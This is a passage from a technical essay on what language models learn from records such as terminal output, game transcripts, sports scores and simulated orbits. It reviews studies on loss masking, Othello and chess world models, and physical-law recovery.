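where $c$ stands for a small constant. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output. By Shannon's standard measure, which sets no limit on computation, the output contains at most 256 bits of information. To a fast learner it looks like almost a million bits of noise, with next to nothing to learn. The noise floor is therefore higher for a real language model than for an ideal predictor.

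An output can also be more informative to a learner with limited computation. The code of `home_share` and the list of results determine the answer 0.25, so the printed answer adds nothing for a reader with unlimited time. Given the code and the list, its mutual information with anything is zero. But a learner that cannot run every program in its corpus still gains from seeing the results. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine which squares of a grid switch on or off. The rules produce shapes that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. A learner too slow to simulate every square can instead learn the shapes and how they behave, and its model may contain far more structure than the rules do.

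The data-processing inequality can therefore be correct and still give a poor idea of what a model gains from computed text. But a simulation adds no information about births in a real maternity ward. A model could learn a lot about the simulation from a million simulated nights, but the average number of births would be whatever the programmer had typed in.

Most real logs mix structure with noise. Take the invented line `job 7f3a9c21 finished in 412 s`. If the system assigns job names at random, the eight characters of the name have a loss of 22 nats however long training lasts. The loss on the running time can fall, because a model can learn how long such jobs take, though perhaps nobody has ever had an opinion about it. A model that treats every whole number up to 1,000 as equally likely has a loss of 6.9 nats on the running time, while a model that has learned that such jobs take between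 391 and 430 seconds has a loss of 3.7.

Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity by measuring how far the loss is above its final level during training and adding this up over all the tokens. The running time would contribute to the total, but the job name would not. They note that epiplexity measures how much a model absorbs, not whether any of it is useful for a particular task.

### Why developers hide outputs from the loss

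Pretraining applies the loss to every token, including job names, but agent training usually doesn't. An agent's transcript alternates between commands from the model and observation tokens from the environment, such as terminal output. Most developers mask the loss on all the observation tokens, so these tokens serve as context but the model isn't trained to predict them.

The obvious argument for masking observations is that an agent never has to write terminal output, because a real terminal does that. Observations also take up a lot of the training data, making up about 45% of the tokens in the 50,000 terminal transcripts used in *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026). An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on the observations solved none of 89 test tasks, so it is clearly possible to emphasize them too much. For Code World Model, Meta's team compromised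 by masking half of the observations at random, because the observations lacked variety.

However, the mask discards nearly all the information from an agent's failures. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and an automatic test marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing, even though the terminal may have returned pages of error messages explaining what went wrong.

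### ECHO

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, proposed removing the mask during reinforcement learning. Their method adds a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{ECHO}}=L_{\text{GRPO}}(\mathcal{A})-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}'}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions where the model wrote a command, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observation positions. $\mathcal{O}'$ leaves out standard warnings about badly formed commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.05. The sum is the ordinary pretraining loss, applied to what the terminal printed after the model's own commands. Computing it needs no extra attempts and very little extra computation, because the model already has to process those tokens.

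ECHO partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models never learn what their actions lead to, because the model generates a command and then trains on the result.

Shrivastava and colleagues compared ECHO with GRPO alone on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. The success counts, out of 445 attempts, are calculated from the percentages they report. The last two columns give success rates on 100 new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks.

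| Starting model | TerminalBench, GRPO | TerminalBench, ECHO | Familiar tasks, GRPO | Familiar tasks, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70% (12) | 5.17% (23) | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, after 15,000 expert transcripts | 7.64% (34) | 7.87% (35) | 63.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.17% (23) | 10.79% (48) | 60.3% | 65.0% |

ECHO roughly doubled the TerminalBench scores of the two models that had not first been trained on expert transcripts, although both scores started very low. For the third model, which had already been trained on a stronger agent's transcripts, the difference was one success. All three models improved on the familiar tasks.

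The evidence that the models learned about terminals from ECHO is stronger. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well the trained models predicted the terminal's output in 2,168 transcripts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-14B, the loss per token fell from 0.24 to 0.07 nats on familiar tasks, which means the typical probability of the correct token rose from 79% to 93%. On less familiar tasks, the loss fell from 0.39 to 0.31 and the probability rose from 68% to 73%. GRPO alone barely changed these figures, even though it made the models better at the tasks. Another model had chosen the commands, so the improvement can't come from ECHO's models using more repetitive commands.

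With the weight on prediction at $\lambda=0.1$, the agents stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The prediction term applies only to the terminal's tokens, so it doesn't directly reward such commands, but it changes the parameters the agent uses to choose its next command. Unlike a fixed pretraining corpus, an agent's training data depends on what the agent does, so the data can get worse as the agent does.

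In a further experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues trained an ECHO model only to predict terminal output, without any signal of whether its attempts had succeeded. After at most 100 training steps, its success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points on one set of Python-writing tasks and 5.2 points on another, but fell by 3.9 points on a third. For the two sets with gains, the researchers had kept only attempts in which every command was valid. They also reported the best result reached during training, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

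### True observations, wrong observations and coin flips

An agent that trains on consequences also gets extra training, which might help by itself. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on two methods related to ECHO, though not on ECHO itself. In the main method, a model reads a situation and an action, reasons about them and predicts what the environment will return. Its reward depends on how closely the prediction matches the real observation. The model then acts as an agent.

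Che and colleagues ran the training again with each real observation replaced by one from a different moment. They also ran it with rewards from a coin flip. These are the results in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, when the game listed the available actions:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
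| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin flips | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting the game but tripled its success rate. Without the list of actions, training on true observations gave the lowest success rate of the three, at 8.95% of attempts compared with more than 14% for both alternatives. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, training on true observations scored slightly higher per attempt, but all the scores were below 2%.

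In every version, including the one with the coin flip, training made the model consider more options before acting and get stuck in loops less often. In the ALFWorld runs with a list, the share of steps that produced no action, often because the model had written an invalid command, fell from 63% to between 14% and 20%. Much of the gain seems to come from practice at playing the game properly, which a model can get without learning the effects of actions such as putting an apple in a microwave.

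The audit discredits any comparison between a method of this kind and an untrained model. ECHO's main comparison is better, because the GRPO models had the same tasks, rewards and number of training steps. But it doesn't rule out that predicting any terminal text would have helped as much. Running ECHO with mismatched output would test this directly.

Zhang and colleagues came close to that test in an earlier stage of training. They trained models to imitate a stronger agent's transcripts, with or without the mask on observations, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning with the mask on. Before reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9.2% of attempts on TerminalBench-2.0 after training on commands only, and in 7.9% after training on observations as well. Shuffling the observations lowered the success rate to 3.7%. Log lines unrelated to the commands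 gave 7.9%, so at this stage real observations were no better than irrelevant text.

A benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning, and the results for that stage do not include the shuffled and irrelevant versions. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained on observations succeeded in 7.2% of attempts, compared with 5.6% for the model trained without them. At 8 billion parameters, it succeeded less often in a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but was more likely to solve a task at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). The stated margins of error cover random variation between attempts but not between training runs, so repeating the whole experiment could easily change differences of this size.

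Zhang and colleagues also tried ECHO on the models that had trained only on commands. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised single-attempt success from 5.6% to 5.9% in the smaller model but lowered it from 12.3% to 9.6% in the larger one. These models had already learned to imitate expert transcripts, and ECHO's original TerminalBench results also show almost no gain for such a model.

They also found that models trained only on commands became worse at predicting terminal output. The mask is supposed to leave the environment out of training, but it let training on commands erode knowledge the models already had.

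Training on true observations teaches a model what its commands lead to, and both ECHO's held-out transcripts and the audit's prediction scores support this. It is much less certain that this knowledge makes a model choose better commands. An agent that is wrong about the world can still succeed through good habits, and being right doesn't prevent it from typing an invalid command. The prediction scores are therefore the relevant evidence for whether a model learns truths from records, and poor performance on household chores does not count against them.

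### Choosing which consequences to learn

Some researchers think the problem is that training treats every observation token alike. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, found that unpredictable tokens, such as product IDs and random strings, account for a disproportionate share of the training signal. If a model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that token's score has magnitude $1-p$. At a probability of 0.01 the magnitude is 0.99, close to the maximum, even if the token is random and no model could have predicted it better.

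Lu and colleagues replaced the loss $-\log p$ with $1-p$, which reduces the push to $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 in the same case. They also trained only on observations that followed commands the model had been unsure about. With both changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 77.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.0% for GRPO alone.

The change is a problem if the model is meant to learn true frequencies. In the invented football league, home sides win 45% of matches, and the usual loss is lowest when the model gives a home win a probability of 0.45. If the model gives a home win probability $p$, the new loss averages $0.45+0.10p$, which is lowest when $p$ is zero. Training would therefore push the model toward predicting that home sides never win. Lu and colleagues limit the effect by ignoring tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, but the loss still doesn't favour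 predictions that match the true frequencies.

Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, train the model on only selected parts of each observation. They split the observation into sentences or parts of a web page, then measure how probable the model's actual next response is given each part alone. Only the parts that score well above average become training targets. On questions that require several searches, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 18.88% correctly with GRPO, 17.71% when ECHO was added and 22.06% with this selection. With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding ECHO improved accuracy from 35.79% to 38.15%, and selection raised it to 40.48%.

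In those search tasks, most of the observation tokens came from Wikipedia sentences. The search engine determined which passages came back, but people wrote them. Observation tokens are therefore only sometimes records. ECHO's poor result on those tasks may be weak evidence about terminals, where programs produce most of the text.

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, trained an agent on written explanations of its environment instead of on the next observation, which often leaves out what the agent needs to know. For example, opening one drawer does not reveal the general rule about which objects have to be clean before the next step. To produce the explanations, they had the agent list three things it believed about its environment and three it was unsure of, searched past transcripts for relevant evidence, and had a 30-billion-parameter model correct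 the beliefs and resolve the uncertainties where it could. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent first trained on these short explanations completed 83.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.8% for one first trained on raw observations and 74.0% for one trained on neither.

Those explanations are authored text based on records, by the definitions used here. Some of the improvement may come from information about kitchens that the larger model already contained. But in a shopping task, the same larger model also summarised the observations for the rival method, and the explanations still did better, 73.4% to 67.2%.

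## Game records and sports scores

A chess game mixes choices and consequences more closely than a terminal transcript does. The players choose every move, but the rules determine which moves are legal and when the game ends.

Here is a complete game in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text format for chess. The moves follow a well-known beginners' trap, but the ratings and punctuation marks are invented.

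```
[WhiteElo "1120"]
[BlackElo "1085"]
1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5! Nf6?? 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

White's queen and bishop both aim at the pawn on f7. Black brings out a knight to attack the queen and overlooks the checkmate.

| Part of the record | What fixed it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 moves Black could legally make at move 3 | The rules and the position | Not written down, but the next move must be one of them |
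| `Nf6` | Black's belief that attacking the queen was a good reply | Authored |
| `#` (checkmate) | The rules, applied to the final position | Record |
| `1-0` (White wins) | The rules and both players' choices | Record |
| `1120` and `1085` | The players' earlier results | Record |
| `!` and `??` | The annotator's opinion of the moves | Authored |

The "!" overrates the move, since Black could have blocked the attack and threatened the queen with 3...g6. Some results depend on opinion too. If Black had resigned before the mate, "1-0" would have recorded Black's belief that the game was lost.

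Many researchers use games from the free chess site Lichess, whose files can also include a computer's evaluation of each position. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes these evaluations and the punctuation marks as inconsistencies that complicate training. The chess models below learned from the moves, and some also learned from the game's result.

### A board that the transcripts never mention

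Researchers can use games played with random moves to study the rules separately from the players' beliefs. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so a reader has to work out the colours.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such transcripts. It had about 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. A program produced the 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, so the games don't reflect anyone's beliefs about good moves.

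In a position with ten legal moves, even a perfect predictor of random play has a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. A model that assigns equal probability to all 60 squares has a loss of 4.1 nats. Learning which moves are legal can therefore reduce the loss by 1.8 nats.

Othello-GPT's most probable next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

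To test whether the model tracked the board, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction, and classifies each square as black, white or empty. A two-layer probe classified 98.3% of squares correctly, compared with at most 74.6% when applied to an untrained network. A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, reached at most 79.6%.

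*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probe did badly. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This lets it treat both players' turns alike. A linear probe that labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" was correct for 99.6% of them.

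Probe scores can look impressive when the task is easy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a guess that gives each disc the colour of the player who placed it and ignores all later flips. That guess is right about 80% of the time (calculated from the reported figures), so the linear black-and-white probe did worse than the guess. The linear mine-and-yours probe recovered 92% of the remaining information, so Nanda's version of the claim is stronger.

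An accurate probe also doesn't show that the model uses the board. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same result by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. The model's predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

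Every Othello player already knows the rules, but no text in the training data stated them or described a board. The model must have inferred the rules from the moves in 20 million games, most of which nobody had looked at. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven other language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello, with accuracies of up to 99%.

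### Enough of the board to predict the next move

Later work suggests that the model relies on its representation of the board less than the first experiments implied. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board becomes correct. Late in the game most empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the model uses both methods.

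In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello models to write out the whole board. Many of the boards contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. When the models adapted to new tasks, they also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

The loss explains much of this. If two boards allow the same moves, confusing them doesn't increase the loss on the next token, although it may cause an error several moves later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the tendency to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the next token. A model trained on records therefore learns most reliably about whatever the next few tokens depend on.

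The 0.01% error rate also counts only the model's most probable move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability of all illegal moves and found that the total rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and its most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe a study in which Vafa found that such a model may predict a move after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, the model produced mostly invalid games.

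Strategy may make the rules harder to learn. Championship games contain neither illegal moves nor moves that no good player would make, so next-token training does little to teach a model to distinguish the two. But Li and colleagues trained on only about 112,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones, and the shortage of data could account for much of the difference.

### Chess models that estimate a player's strength

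Karvonen (2024) suspected that the shortage of data was the cause, so *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* used chess, where human games are plentiful. He trained a 50-million-parameter model on 16 million games, one character at a time, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. A linear probe on the model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

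The games also contained evidence of the players' skill, which random play lacks. A second probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The model had not seen any ratings, but had estimated the players' strength from their moves, because weak and strong players tend to continue differently. A player's moves can reveal their strength even if the player doesn't know it, much as Murdoch's prose contained signs of an illness she did not know she had.

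Karvonen also changed how well the model played. He subtracted its average activations in games by weak players from those in games by strong players, and added the difference to its activations while it played against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. When each game started with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. When games began from the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. One explanation is that random opening moves resemble weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. If so, the model was capable of better moves than the ones it normally chose, like the model that predicts "24" in essays and 20 in the ward's log.

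When Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal board, 92.0% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They trained 24 chess models and pitted each against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. None of the models was reliable. For the model trained on ten million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, the results were:

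| How the opponent chose its legal moves | Success in provoking an illegal move |
|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply as probable as possible | 97.2% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| To make the probe's board as wrong as possible | 54.1% |

If the model chose its moves using the board that the probe reads, making that board wrong should have caused more illegal moves than playing at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their models, but their probes read only the last layer. In Karvonen's larger model, the board was most accurate around layer 12 of 16, so the last layer may be the wrong one to probe.

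Random opponents succeeded only 10.7% of the time against the model trained on 16 million human games. The model may have followed the rules better, or it may have won before it had many chances to break them.

### Why some chess models outplay the people they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chess model could become stronger than every player in its training data. They took about a billion Lichess games and trained separate models on those between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only each game's moves and result. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish.

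The outcome depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that determines how strongly a model favours its most probable moves. In the usual form, a move with probability $p_i$ receives the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the model almost always plays its most probable move. At 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

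Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat the best player it learned from at a temperature of 1, if each player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. Its average performance then equals the average of the players' performances. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the moves that the players choose most often, much like a vote.

Suppose three players each find the one good move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise blunder. This is how often a model that imitates them would play the good move:

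| Temperature | Each player has a different blunder | All three have the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the players share a blunder, a low temperature makes the model worse than any of them.

For the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. These results fit the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional serious blunders.

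Zhang and colleagues think the model with a cap of 1500 failed to improve because its sources' mistakes were less varied. Its training games did contain a narrower range of moves in common positions, which supports this explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

#### Did the results help?

The result comes last in the transcripts, so the model has to predict every move before reaching it. The loss doesn't reward the model for preferring moves that lead to wins. Suppose there are no draws, and in some position 70% of players choose move A and win 40% of the time, while the rest choose move B and win 60% of the time. The loss on the move is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, so at a low temperature it will play A.

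The loss on the result trains the model to predict a win 40% of the time after A and 60% after B. The model could therefore learn that B does better, even if every player believes the opposite, and still play A. Learning to predict results may also help the model represent positions. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the model's activations, positions with similar winning chances tended to be near each other. But the improvement in play appeared only at low temperatures and disappeared where the moves were less varied, so it probably came from pooling the players' beliefs. Training the same models without the results would test this more directly.

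Putting the result first would give it more influence. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes models whose training lines begin with the result, so a user can ask for a game that White wins. In the example, the probability of B would then be

$$P(B\mid\text{win})=\frac{0.30\times0.60}{0.70\times0.40+0.30\times0.60}=39\%.$$

This is higher than 30%, but A remains the more probable move. B might also have the higher win rate only because stronger players tend to choose it.

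#### Other ways to outperform one's sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can do better than each of its sources. They tested these with facts about invented people and places, written up by simulated experts.

The chess models averaged out separate mistakes, which Abreu and colleagues call skill denoising. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

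Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as experts write more about the subjects they know. A model trained on text from enough such experts came close to perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

In skill generalization, a model combines facts that no single expert knows all of, as Swanson did with fish oil. This was harder for the model, which answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It answered more than 60% correctly when it could write out the intermediate step.

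In all three cases, somebody already believed each fact the model needed. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model finds something that none of its sources could supply. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. So these improvements give little evidence about what records add.

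#### Which games a developer keeps

Developers can also select games by stronger players. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on OpenAI's models, the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data were all by players rated 1800 or higher. These games record the moves people chose, which were not always the best ones. Since ratings are based on game results, the filter uses those results to select whose beliefs the model will imitate. It removes many blunders, but not the mistakes that strong players share.

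Chess may be a noticeable part of language-model training data. The forum post *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that when OpenAI's model davinci-002 generated text without a prompt, 4% of the documents were chess games. The share of tokens is probably lower because chess games are short, and later training may have used a different mixture. Chess games are plentiful, and *UniMaia* (2026) describes a dataset of about 5.2 billion games from Lichess alone.

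### Sports scores and chance

The rules of chess determine exactly which moves are legal, but a football score depends heavily on luck. Suppose one team averages 1.5 goals a match and its opponent averages 1.0, and their goals follow independent Poisson distributions. The better team wins only 49% of the time, draws 26% and loses 25%.

A model that assigns equal probability to the three outcomes has a loss of 1.10 nats on the result, while a model with the exact values of both averages has a loss of 1.05. At that rate, about ninety matches provide as much evidence as a year of full moons did against the folk belief about births. A club takes a little over two seasons to play that many league matches, and many of its players may have changed by then.

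Unlike the ward's log, sports results are widely read. Bookmakers and bettors, who have money at stake, study past scores closely. What they learn shapes the betting odds, which also reflect news of injuries and other opinions. A league table therefore probably adds little to what people already believe. A model that learned only from old scores would also miss recent injuries.

Several groups tested language models on the 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup. They collected forecasts before kickoff because a model may have memorized the scores of past matches. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, for example, Schröder and Weinmann (2026) timestamped every forecast from seven models and logged the tools each model used.

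*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents with a bookmaker. The agents made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market, but they differed considerably in how well their stated probabilities matched the outcomes and in how sensibly they bet.

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that the best system it tested was slightly better than both the betting market and human fans at predicting results and exact scores. However, with 104 matches and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one forecaster's accuracy is about 5 percentage points. Choosing the best of several systems also makes a lucky result more likely.

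These contests measure how well a whole forecasting system works, but not what it learned from old scores in pretraining. In WorldCupArena, each model either received a package of evidence or searched for its own. A system that can find the bookmaker's odds could match the market by repeating them. To measure how much past scores contribute, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them, then test both without access to news.

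Past scores are most likely to improve on the market's odds where bettors share a bias, such as the tendency in some betting markets to overrate outsiders. Suppose the odds imply that a certain kind of outsider wins 10% of its matches, but the true figure is 8%. A model that predicted 8% would have a loss only 0.0024 nats per match lower than one that predicted 10%, so it would take about 1,900 such matches for the results to favour 8% by a hundred to one. A single World Cup has far too few matches to reveal the error. Decades of league results could reveal it, if bookmakers have not already noticed it.

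## Measurements of nature and the laws behind them

Gravity works the same way now as it did in Kepler's time, whereas a football club's strength can change within a season. Measurements of nature should therefore be one of the best sources of lasting truths for a model that learns from records. What the model learns depends on whether the underlying law can be inferred from the measurements and whether predicting them requires that law.

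### Two laws that produce the same orbit

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an object circling a fixed centre and two laws that could explain its motion. Under one law, the pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, and under the other it grows in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. If the two pulls are equally strong at a distance of 1, an object circling at that distance follows the same path at the same speed under both laws. Even an endless, perfectly accurate log of that orbit therefore provides none of the one bit of information needed to choose between them.

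A different experiment, releasing an object from rest at a distance of 2, can distinguish the laws because the pull there is 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like law. After 0.4 units of time, the positions predicted by the two laws differ by 0.138 units. With a typical sensor error of 0.1, a single reading would point to the wrong law about 25% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the average of readings from ten releases.

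A log of many different orbits would also distinguish the two laws. Under the spring-like law, every object would take the same time to complete an orbit, but Earth takes one year and Neptune about 165. If a model trained on varied orbits fails to learn the law of gravity, the failure is therefore not due to a lack of data that distinguishes the two laws.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues, who also studied the Othello models, trained a model on such a collection. They simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and with suns of different masses, ignoring the planets' pull on one another. They logged the positions at intervals of a week or six months, and divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The range was 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, so each bin was about 2.1 million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer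 (the usual kind of language-model network) with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of these logs to predict the next token.

It predicted new orbits very well. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The next test was whether the model could make use of Newton's law of gravitation,

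$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further, to output the force on a planet. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To describe its predictions, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which includes neither the distance nor the sun's mass. When they instead used a simple nearest-neighbour method, given the true masses, positions and velocities, the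 same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

That comparison favours the simple method. A planet's own mass barely affects its path, so a log of its positions contains almost no information about the mass, even though the force depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the model the force at two points on each test orbit. The odd formulas are also weak evidence that the model had learned five odd laws. If its predictions followed no simple rule, the search would still return some formula, probably a different one for each sample.

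Two other results are harder to explain away. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces on each orbit, which removed the masses and left only distance and direction to learn. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do depend on the masses. Symbolic regression again gave a wrong law.

Three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did mostly poorly in a small test. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to fill in the rest. All three had presumably learned Newton's law from physics textbooks, so a model can learn a law from authored text and still not apply it to a column of numbers.

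### The inductive bias probe

Force might just be hard to learn, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when several fit the data. The probe fine-tunes many copies of a model on small, made-up tasks and checks whether the copies' answers depend on the true state of the world.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on pad 1 and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. A model learns to predict the calls without any mention of pads. The frog is on pad 1 after either "right, left" or "stay", and on pad 2 after "right".

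To run the probe, a researcher flips a coin for each pad to label it 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the model on some labelled sequences of calls, and asks the copy to label other sequences. The researcher then repeats this with new coin flips. Write $\phi(x)$ for the pad where sequence $x$ ends, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label that a copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$ gives it. The score for respecting state is

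$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right],$$

and the score for distinguishing state is

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right].$$

Here are invented results for four copies:

| Copy | "right, left" (pad 1) | "stay" (pad 1) | "right" (pad 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

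The two sequences that end on pad 1 get the same label from three of the four copies, so R-IB is 3/4. Comparing each sequence's labels with those for "right" gives eight pairs, three of which differ, so D-IB is 3/8. A model that tracked the pads perfectly would have an R-IB of 1. Its D-IB would average 1/2, because coin flips give two pads different labels half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

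With five pads, every model the researchers tested always predicted a legal next call. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For the orbits, they used a version of the probe with continuous outputs. The model often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

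A model with a low probe score may still have learned something useful. The Othello transformer did no better on the probe than one without pretraining, but after fine-tuning it correctly identified which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% without pretraining.

### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the experiment represented positions. Before training, the token for bin 3,500 is no more similar to the token for bin 3,501 than to the one for bin 12. The model has to learn from the logs which bins are neighbours, and without accurate distances it can hardly learn a force that depends on distance.

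To see how well the model had learned the map, Liu and colleagues searched its token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) for a direction that matched the true coordinate. The best direction had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. The embeddings preserved the rough layout of space but scrambled it locally, so the points of a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds.

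In smaller experiments on a simple wave, the part of the map that a model failed to learn followed the rule

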